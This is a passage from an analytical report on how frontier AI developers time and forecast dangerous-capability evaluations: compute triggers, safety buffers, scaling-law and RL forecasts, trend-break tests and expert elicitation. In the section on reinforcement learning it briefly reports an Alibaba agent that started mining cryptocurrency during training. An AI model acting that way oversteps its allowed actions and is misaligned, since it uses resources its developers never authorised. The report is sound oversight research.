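| 4x | At 4x | 33% |
| 6x | At 6x | 50% |

The 4x and 6x rules each trigger one test, but the 4x rule triggers it earlier and then lets effective compute triple before the next test. Under the 2x rule, effective compute at most doubles between tests.

The schedule depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If the team ignored its better methods and counted only raw operations, the run would look like a sixfold increase. The 4x rule would then require a test two-thirds of the way through instead of one-third, and the 6x rule would require none before the end. If the new methods were three times as efficient, the true increase would be eighteenfold. The 4x rule would then require a second test at 16x, near the end of the run, which a team relying on its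 original estimate would not have planned.

A test partway through a run can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic warned that performance may not rise evenly with compute during training and that an unfinished model has not yet been fully fine-tuned. It therefore committed to doing some fine-tuning on checkpoints before testing them, and said it might do the full fine-tuning at higher levels of risk. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A low score on a checkpoint that hasn't been fine-tuned is therefore weak evidence that the run can safely continue.

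Suppose the developer gives its already evaluated model an RL run that adds 5% to the compute. The total rises to 1.05x, which triggers none of the three rules. The developer could do nineteen such runs in a row without reaching 2x, and it would need sixty to reach 4x. Adding a new scaffold would not raise the total at all, because it uses no training compute. Alibaba's agent started mining cryptocurrency during RL with tools, the kind of run that these rules can easily miss.

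### The safety buffer

Developers can't test a model continuously, so they have to allow for what it might learn between tests. They do this by setting a warning level below the capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The gap between the two is called the safety buffer. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute, larger than the 4x interval between its tests, so that training could continue while the evaluators worked.

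Suppose a model would reach the capability threshold at an effective compute of T, so the warning fires at T/6. In the worst case, the model is just below T/6 at one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold, to two-thirds of T, by the next. The warning fires at that second test, and effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model crosses the threshold.

In the example above, the test at 4x comes after 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the run reaches 3 × 10²⁶ after growing by a further factor of 1.5. If the whole run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, the evaluators have about 17 days. A year later, Anthropic aimed to complete a comprehensive assessment in about a month. A thorough evaluation might therefore finish too late unless the developer slowed or paused the run.

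On paper, Google had a smaller margin. It wanted warning tests that a model would trigger before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. But it also tested at intervals of 6x in effective compute, so a model that narrowly missed the warning could be on the edge of the critical level by the next test, with no time left for the evaluation itself. Google could have avoided this by making its warnings more sensitive than the minimum.

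Fine-tuning and scaffolds also use up part of the buffer. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 frontier developers increased raw compute by 4.2x a year, while better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8x and post-training improvements to about 3x, for a combined 35x. If the post-training figure, which was informal, is right, three months of such improvements are equivalent to about 1.3x and six months to about 1.7x. A model that gained just under 4x from pretraining would reach about 5.3x with three months of post-training progress, which is within a 6x buffer, but about 6.9x with six months, which exceeds it.

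Those are averages, and some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues compared would each use up a 6x buffer. Developers can reduce this problem by testing each model with the best techniques they already have, as Anthropic said it would do. The buffer then has to cover only techniques that appear after the test. But exploratory runs often try out a new technique, which the last test can't have included.

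A more basic difficulty is that the buffer measures compute, while the danger comes from ability. A sixfold increase in compute might bring steady improvement in one skill and a sudden jump in another. Zvi thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that it might fail to anticipate what was coming precisely when something discontinuous happens.

### What replaced the fixed intervals

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x interval but extended the three-month limit to six months. It had found that the shorter limit pushed teams to evaluate often instead of evaluating more thoroughly or improving their methods. It also dropped the 6x buffer because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be, though that uncertainty could equally have justified a larger one. It instead required informal forecasts of how much further training and better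 techniques would improve a model's results before the next round of evaluations.

Anthropic's change log records no further change to this schedule until February 2026, when the company rewrote the whole policy. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no compute interval. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These conditions apply to deployed models, so a training run no longer triggers a test under the policy just by using more compute.

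Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones may set the pace. That explains why it stopped promising certain safeguards unconditionally, but not why it gave up a testing interval. The policy comes closer to explaining this when it acknowledges that AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

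The other two developers also revised their policies. OpenAI replaced its beta framework in April 2025. The new system, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, includes "scalable evaluations" and a way to check that they measure the right things. OpenAI said one reason for the revision was that safeguarding stronger models would take more planning and coordination. That is a reason to prepare earlier, but it has no direct bearing on the 2x interval. Google issued a second version in February 2025. AGORA's summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) mentions tests of how close a model is to a critical level, but no multiple of compute. Google had issued two more versions by April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

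Provisions on how often to evaluate remained common, appearing in nine of the twelve developers' policies that METR compared in March 2025. But Anthropic's move from a number to a judgment makes its testing decisions harder for outsiders to check. An outsider who knows a run's compute can work out whether a 4x rule required a test, but can't easily dispute a company's opinion that its new model is not significantly more capable than the last.

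### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A short interval between tests is practical only if most of the tests take little effort. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to start with a simple test, such as a multiple-choice one, and run a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. The 2024 version formalized this sequence, starting with a preliminary assessment of whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. This meant that the model had either gained at least 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas or accumulated six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. A model that met either condition went on to a comprehensive assessment, which a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order at any time.

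The Frontier Model Forum describes what the later stages might involve. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, evaluators can test whether it has a specific skill that experts consider a bottleneck to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices a sequence of tasks and comparing how well they do with and without the model.

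A quick first test has to be more sensitive than the more intensive ones that follow, because a model it misses isn't tested further. Refusals are a particular problem because a model that has learned to decline dangerous requests may score badly on a test of a skill it has. This is why Anthropic wanted evaluators to guard against false reassurance from safety training.

### Milestones in a reinforcement learning run

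For RL, a developer needs milestones that don't depend on total compute. METR suggests light, possibly automated tests at every doubling of effective compute and after each post-training phase. Its draft, which it offers as an example rather than a recommendation, adds tests before more teams get access to the model, the model gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations, and when it shows new abilities on benchmarks. A material change in the model's capabilities, behaviour or access leads to a full assessment.

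A developer can recognise most of these milestones without a scaling law. The test after each post-training phase is the weakest for this purpose, because a long RL run may be a single phase, which would be tested only at the end. A developer could add tests within the run by counting RL compute separately. If the last RL run it evaluated used 10²⁴ operations and the new one will use 5 × 10²⁴, RL compute rises fivefold even though total compute barely changes. Under a rule based on doublings, the developer would then test at 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

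Checkpoints set by compute would schedule evaluations without predicting their results. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that the established scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that there is no comparable basis for compute spent afterwards. So it makes sense to add milestones based on what the model is doing, such as the first time it completes a task much longer than any it managed before. In self-play, the developer could test the model whenever it invents harder tasks than those in the last sample that staff examined.

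### Compute as a proxy for risk

The best argument for compute triggers is that they are practical. Heim and Koessler compare compute with other possible measures and find that it is easy to calculate, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without learning the details of the model. It is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a limit will generally get a weaker model. Since compute costs money, a threshold mostly spares small organisations. A direct estimate of risk would be a better guide, but nobody can produce a reliable one at the planning stage.

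These advantages apply mainly to raw compute, and some disappear when the developer adjusts for better methods to get effective compute. A cloud company can count the hours its chips ran, but it can't check a claim that a secret new technique is twice as efficient, because the evidence is the developer's own small experiments. Effective compute tracks ability more closely, but outsiders have to trust the developer's figure. A regulator might therefore prefer raw compute, while a safety team inside the company, with access to the experiments, has good reason to use effective compute.

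The main argument against using raw compute as a trigger is that its relation to ability keeps changing. Anthropic estimates algorithmic progress at 2.8x a year. At that rate, a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations could match one that needed 10²⁶ three years earlier. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a compute threshold can exclude small models with harmful abilities while overwhelming evaluators with large models that have only benign abilities. It also reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in developers' policies, and concludes that a compute threshold is at best an initial filter.

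Heim and Koessler largely agree. They would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and the results of that examination to decide which safeguards to require. They reply to the argument about algorithmic progress that the shift is likely to be gradual, so regulators can adjust the threshold over time, lowering it as methods improve or raising it if models above it turn out to pose little risk.

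This reply is reasonable when most new models are larger versions of old ones. It is weaker for exploratory runs, because an abrupt shift would come from an experiment with a new method. The industry's average rate of progress gives little assurance about any one experiment.

They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, although a recital to the EU's AI Act counts later training too. Fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. Developers also fine-tune so often that recounting compute each time would be impractical. This simplification is sensible for a regulator deciding which models to oversee, but a developer deciding which runs to review should not copy it. It leaves out RL and fine-tuning, and by 2026 OpenAI regarded frontier RL runs as some of its riskiest work.

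### Planned compute and checkpoint tests

A trigger based on planned compute can require review before a run starts, because the developer knows the planned compute when it approves the budget. A trigger based on a checkpoint can use the same threshold, but a checkpoint can be tested only after training has started, so the test cannot prevent theft or harmful actions earlier in the run.

The historical intervals were mostly rules about testing. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required an internal forecast of a model's capabilities before each run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level, but the forecast was meant to inform executives and the board and did not commit the company to any action. The same policy listed "safety review of new training runs" among the internal procedures that Anthropic would document and test, but did not tie that review to the 4x figure or any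 other number.

A developer could require a review before any run planned to exceed, say, 2x the effective compute of the last model it fully evaluated. It should measure from that model rather than from the last run, because otherwise a team could avoid review by splitting a large increase into several small ones. The run in the example, at 12x, would be reviewed before it started, and the reviewers could make sure that evaluators are available when the checkpoint tests are due.

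They could also plan for an uncertain multiplier at this stage. If the team thinks its new methods are between 1.5 and 4 times as efficient as the old ones, the planned increase is between 9x and 24x. Under a 4x rule, the team would run one test during the run based on the low estimate, or two based on the high estimate, after 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Scheduling by the high estimate adds one evaluation and brings the first test forward to a sixth of the way through the run.

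## Forecasting a run's capabilities before it starts

With a compute trigger, a developer knows when to test a model but not what score to expect. To judge before training whether a run might cross a capability threshold, the developer needs to estimate both the expected score on a relevant test and how far the actual score could plausibly land from it. Developers usually extrapolate the expected score from existing models, and they can estimate the likely error from the accuracy of past extrapolations. For exploratory runs, the likely error often matters more, because a new method can make extrapolation unreliable without giving developers a reason to change the expected score.

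### From compute to loss to a test score

Loss is the easiest to forecast. A team fits the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−a) to small models, then uses it to predict the loss L at the planned compute C. Suppose the fit gives an exponent a of 0.05 and an irreducible loss E of 1.5, and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a loss of 2.5. The reducible part of that loss is 1.0. A run with 100 times as much compute multiplies this part by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, so the team forecasts a loss of about 2.29.

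Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe these laws as well established for pretraining. But nobody can tell from a loss of 2.29 whether a model could break into a company's network. The team needs a second curve, from loss to test scores. A common form is

y = k × e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the model's error in predicting held-out text, and k, c and b are constants that the team fits to models it has already tested. Entering the forecast error for x gives a forecast score.

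This second step often fails. Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. Seemingly minor details also changed the result. On one question-answering test, measuring loss on programming code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. This complicates OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a shared measure.

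Some of these failures may reflect limited data. One test showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in another study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques might help.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network that predicts later scores from the model's losses on individual tokens, since an average over all tokens hides much of the change. The network's mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a standard formula. It also correctly ranked competing model designs by final performance 76.6% of the time. These are good results for a team choosing between training recipes. But a safety reviewer usually cares about one or two hazardous abilities, and the forecast for one of those could be far off even when the average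 error across 66 tasks is small.

Another approach forecasts the model's loss on the test's own answers and then converts that loss into a score. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this avoids some of the jumps in test scores but requires a fixed set of possible answers. A multiple-choice biology exam meets that requirement, but an open-ended hacking exercise, which more closely resembles the dangerous activity, does not.

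### Existing models, small trials and checkpoints

A team can make a rough forecast without training any models. In observational scaling, researchers collect the benchmark scores of many public models, fit a common scale of ability that explains most of the differences in scores, and relate each model's position on that scale to its training compute. The team can then use a planned run's compute to forecast its capabilities.

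Fine-tuning and other post-training methods weaken this relationship because they can raise scores a lot without any change in pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore fits the best score that models reach at each level of compute, not the average. The best score is also more useful for safety, since a developer wants to know what the model could do after someone has worked hard to improve it. But the public models were all built with existing methods, so for an exploratory run the forecast is a baseline, roughly what would happen if the new idea made no difference.

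To learn what the new idea does, the team has to try it at a small scale. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how small such a trial can be by forecasting the benchmark success rate of Pythia-12B, a finished model trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. The researchers fitted a curve using only models trained with less compute, compared its forecast with the actual result, and repeated this with lower and lower compute limits. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of Pythia-12B's training compute. When all the models fell below that range, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

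If the same factor holds elsewhere, a run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations needs a trial of about 6 × 10²⁴. That trial would use almost 300 times as much compute as training Pythia-12B did, so a developer can't assume that every trial is too small to need screening.

The team learns more from trials when it gives each model many attempts. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 tries will usually score zero on a test with ten attempts, but with 1,000 attempts it has a 63% chance of at least one success. Measuring such low success rates lets the team fit a curve to them before the ability shows up in an ordinary test.

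Fine-tuning small models can serve the same purpose. A model may fail a test mainly because it has had little practice at that kind of task. The team trains models of several sizes on examples of the task, measures how their scores change with model size and the number of examples, and extrapolates to the planned model. Similarly, under METR's template for companies behind the frontier, the developer would fit curves for scores on hazardous tests against both training compute and the effort spent drawing out the ability, which can include fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks. If a small model succeeds after modest practice, a larger one may need little or none. A failure is less informative, because the examples may have been poor or the model too small to benefit from them. The method also creates small models with a hazardous skill, so the answer to question 8 of the screening form would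 be "yes" for these trials.

The template makes these forecasts part of a safety case, which the developer writes before scaling up a leading model and a third party has to approve. In it, the developer argues from evaluations, scaling laws and transcripts that the next round of training will not take the model past a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards. This process is close to a prior review, but it was designed for scaling up a known model, and the safety case would be harder to write for a new method.

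### Curves for reinforcement learning

RL needs a different curve, because developers track the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100% and often levels off much earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after the run has used compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, M is 10,000 hours of processor time and B is 1, then R will reach 0.4 after 10,000 hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

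Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 processor-hours and fitted the S-curve to the first half of the run. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the model levelled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind common in pretraining, fitted to the same data, predicted the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out a little more of the early training, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

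The researchers also repeated a shorter run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they suggest 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error. Even this small error matters when a team wants to predict when in a run a model will reach a threshold. In the example above, the model reaches 0.5 after 30,000 hours. If the true ceiling is 0.62, it reaches 0.5 after 25,000 hours, and if it is 0.58, after about 37,500. Reviewers who relied on this forecast would need to schedule the checkpoint test before 25,000 hours.

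The researchers got the good result with a recipe they had chosen for its stability. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours, when too many of the model's answers ran over the length limit. Changes to a recipe could also move the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set-up but made little difference in another. Someone reading a plan would probably not have identified arithmetic precision as the change most likely to produce a stronger model.

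Forecasts are also less reliable outside the subject a model is trained on. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on problems held back from the training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable in mathematics but much less so in coding and planning.

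The researchers compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while the other model began to level off as the S-curve predicted. At step 200, a developer would have had little basis for choosing between the two formulas, so for a safety decision it makes sense to plan for the higher forecast.

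None of this evidence covers the RL runs that seem most worrying, such as ROME's, in which the model could act on a computer and the tasks were open-ended. Both teams trained on problems that software can mark right or wrong, and Khatri and colleagues list agents that interact with an environment over many turns as future work.

### Trends in task length

A percentage score is a poor summary of what an agent can do over several hours, so evaluators also measure the length of the tasks it can finish. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and estimate the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. If this length is h₀ today and doubles every d months, the forecast after t months is

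h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

With invented values of 8 hours and a doubling time of six months, the forecast for a year from now is 32 hours.

This kind of forecast extends a trend over calendar time. It is useful for deciding when to have stronger safeguards ready, but it can't distinguish between experiments run in the same month. It also requires tasks that the best models fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 quotes METR's findings from 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR thought the model was roughly in line with the trend but could not set an upper limit on its abilities with those tasks.

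Once models pass nearly every task in a test, a developer has little left to extrapolate. Anthropic also had this problem with its own tests of AI research skill. It had used them to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. Mythos 5 passed the level set for top human performance on all but one, so the company stopped relying on them for that purpose. As a result, it was less confident in its August assessment of a newer internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

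### Abilities that appear suddenly

All these methods assume that the curve will continue its earlier trend. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks where this assumption failed. Small models did no better than chance, with no sign of progress, but larger ones succeeded. Researchers called such abilities emergent. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, developers can't foresee them from trials on small models.

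In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Gradual improvement at each step therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

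The reply helps with forecasting, because a team can measure the steps separately and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because a cyberattack either works or doesn't, and the all-or-nothing score may be the one that reflects the harm. A developer who tracks only completed attacks will still be surprised, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

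By 2025 neither side's account explained every case. Lourie and colleagues accept that using a different score sometimes removes the jump, but they cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". Lourie and colleagues also found irregular behaviour of several kinds among the 46 tasks, including abrupt jumps.

Cheng and colleagues add a possible explanation for RL. They found that a model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per problem after training, down from 3.24 before. In their mathematical model, RL mostly changes how often an AI picks approaches it already has, and this alone can produce large gains on problems it used to solve very rarely. On one planning task, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

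This can't settle whether RL also creates new abilities. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. But an original model that uses an approach 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of not using it in 16 attempts. So it makes sense to sample the starting model heavily on hazardous tasks before an RL run. If it succeeds even once in 1,000 attempts, training might make that success common.

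Two runs with the same recipe can also turn out differently by chance, because their random starting conditions differ. Khatri and colleagues' three runs agreed closely, but on an average over 1,000 mathematics problems and under a stable recipe. A single ability could vary more. If one run in five acquired some skill, three repeated runs would all miss it about half the time. A developer that repeats a trial and gets similar averages should also check whether the runs succeeded on the same tasks.

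### Testing for a break in the trend

Developers can also check whether recent models have departed from the old trend. Anthropic introduced such a check in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, adapting an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. The index uses a method from exam design that places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its level. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

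The company plotted its best models against time and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen break and one after. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one to measure how much progress sped up. It tried three possible breaks and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the lowest ratio comes from putting the break at the model Opus 4.5, with growth rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8.

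The range is wide because the later line is fitted to only a few models, those that advanced Anthropic's frontier. Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result held. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the new model's score. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's capabilities precisely.

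According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had been 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. In June, Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that progress had jumped once and then resumed at the old rate.

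For exploratory runs, the cause of the shift matters more than the ratio. Anthropic attributed the shift to particular advances by its human researchers but said it could not publish the supporting details. If that is right, a forecast that extended the old line to Mythos Preview would have been off by 5.8 points because of new methods, which exploratory runs are meant to find.

An overall index can also hide a jump in one area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill. A developer worried about hacking should run the trend test on hacking scores as well as on the general index.

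A trend test needs a finished model or at least a checkpoint, so it can't show in advance that the next run will break the trend. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. Before a run, past breaks are most useful as evidence of how large forecast errors can be.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

A forecast and its likely error together give a probability. Suppose a team expects a planned model to score 60 on a hazardous-skills test, and the capability threshold is 72. When the team checked similar forecasts against finished runs, the errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, which means that about two-thirds of the results fell within 8 points of the forecast. If the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance of reaching the threshold is

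P = 1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

T is the threshold, m is the forecast, s is the standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The threshold is 12 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the forecast, so the chance of reaching it is about 7%.

Now suppose the team switches to a new architecture. Small trials give no reason to expect a higher or lower score, so the central forecast is still 60. But the team can no longer be confident that its past forecasting errors apply, and it judges that the standard deviation should be 16. The threshold is now only 0.75 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of crossing it is about 23%. A company that reviews any run with at least a 10% chance of crossing the threshold would review the second plan but not the first.

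Novelty makes an even greater difference when the threshold is further away, as the table shows for a second threshold of 84.

| Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 72 | Chance of reaching 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 23% | 7% |

Doubling the standard deviation of the forecast error roughly triples the chance of reaching 72 but multiplies the chance of reaching 84 by about 50. The most dangerous capabilities usually have the highest thresholds, so for them the error estimate matters more than the forecast itself.

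If the sources of error are independent, the team can calculate the combined standard deviation by squaring the standard deviation of each, adding the squares, and taking the square root. For the total to rise from 8 to 16 points, the new architecture would have to add an error of about 14 points, which is a strong claim, and a reviewer should ask what supports it. The threshold can be uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to real danger. In the original example, an uncertainty of 6 points in the threshold raises the combined standard deviation from 8 to 10 and the chance of crossing from 7% to about 12%.

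A bell curve may not fit an experiment that either works or doesn't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new method makes no difference, leaving the forecast at 60, and a 10% chance that it succeeds and raises the forecast to 75, with a standard deviation of 8 in both cases. The average forecast rises only to 61.5, but the chance of reaching 72 is again about 12%, and more than half of that comes from the case where the method succeeds. Researchers proposing an experiment can often say what success would look like, so the reviewer can ask them what score they would expect if the method worked.

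### What the forecasts leave out

Scores measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. To estimate a new model's dispositions, developers mostly reason from earlier models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes the company's argument that its newest models probably have no severe and widespread misalignment, because earlier models trained in similar ways had shown none and the company thinks it would have noticed. This argument is reasonable for a model made by a familiar process. It is weaker for an exploratory run that changes the training method, because the new model is no longer similar to earlier ones in the way the argument requires, and the company has no curve for predicting dispositions instead.

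A team also can't forecast an ability it doesn't measure. Cheng and colleagues trained two different base models on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. A curve fitted to mathematics scores would have missed both changes. Before a run, the team can at least test the starting model and the models from the small trials on a broad set of hazardous skills, including some not obviously related to the training tasks.

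Capabilities are hardest to forecast when nobody has tried the method before. An S-curve with a known starting score has three unknown constants, so a team can fit it exactly to the results of three small trials, but an exact fit leaves no errors from which to estimate the standard deviation. By comparison, Khatri and colleagues had about 75 measurements for the fit to their longest run. If the team runs more trials, each somewhat larger than the last, it can forecast each result and check it before starting the next trial. Until it has those results, it has to rely mainly on human forecasters to estimate the error.

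## Asking experts what a run might produce

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting probability estimates from experts and combining them. For an exploratory run, experts can estimate how likely the new method is to work and how far the result could land from the forecast, neither of which developers can get from old scaling curves. In the earlier example of a hazardous-skills test, raising the standard deviation from 8 to 16 points roughly tripled the chance of reaching the threshold of 72. Someone has to choose that standard deviation, and a panel that follows fixed steps leaves a record that others can check.

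### A protocol for one run

Most structured methods descend from Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the participants answer again. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Participants don't meet, so they don't learn, for example, that the lowest estimate came from the head of research. However, two people may read a question differently, and finding that out through written summaries is slow.

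The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates and adds a group discussion. Each participant studies the material alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with it tend to set their limits too close to it. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the participants discuss why they differ. They then estimate again in private, and the coordinator pools the second estimates with a formula, so the group doesn't have to agree.

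IDEA is probably the better fit for a prior review. When people disagree about an unfamiliar run, one of them often knows something the others don't, and an hour's conversation can reveal it. A panel of about eight could include three people from other teams in the company, three outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, and two members of the team that proposed the run. Those two would brief the others and record estimates, but the coordinator would leave their estimates out of the pooled result.

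The time experts need to spend is modest for a large run. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), a recurring survey, spent a median of 44 minutes on each round of questions. Two rounds of that length and an hour's discussion would take each panellist about two and a half hours, plus reading time. That is too long to spend on every small experiment, so the panel should consider only the runs that screening has flagged.

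The questions need the most care, because the answers must be scorable. A suitable question is whether the final checkpoint will score 72 or more on the hazardous-skills test when evaluators give it the tools named in the plan and 100 attempts at each task. "Could this model be dangerous at hacking?" is too vague for anyone to score the answers. The panellists can also give a range they are 90% sure will contain the test score. If the pooled range runs from 34 to 86 and errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation is the width divided by 3.29, or about 16. Other questions can cover behaviour, such as whether monitors will record a network connection that no task required.

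A recent forecast about mathematics shows how much the wording matters. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous problems. The median answers were 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 (*Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

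Yet the correct answer for 2027 will be "no", because the question counts only solutions that the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), explains that he cut his 2027 estimate to 2% after finding this rule, while giving 40% for 2030. He will score well for 2027, but anyone who read his 2% as a forecast of mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

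Asking people to predict each other's answers causes a different confusion, between how many experts favor an outcome and how likely they think it is. If 80% of a panel thinks an outcome is the most likely one, each of them might still give it only a 40% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report of one such LEAP question after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A developer should ask for the chance directly.

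After the run, the coordinator scores each estimate. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The developer can learn very little about a forecaster from one score, so it has to keep the records for years.

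### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a way to weight experts by how well they answer test questions. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten or more quantities that the coordinator knows and the experts do not. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The coordinator measures the gap between these shares, p, and the actual ones, s, as

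D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. For N test questions, the coordinator finds it by comparing 2 × N × D with a chi-squared distribution that has three degrees of freedom.

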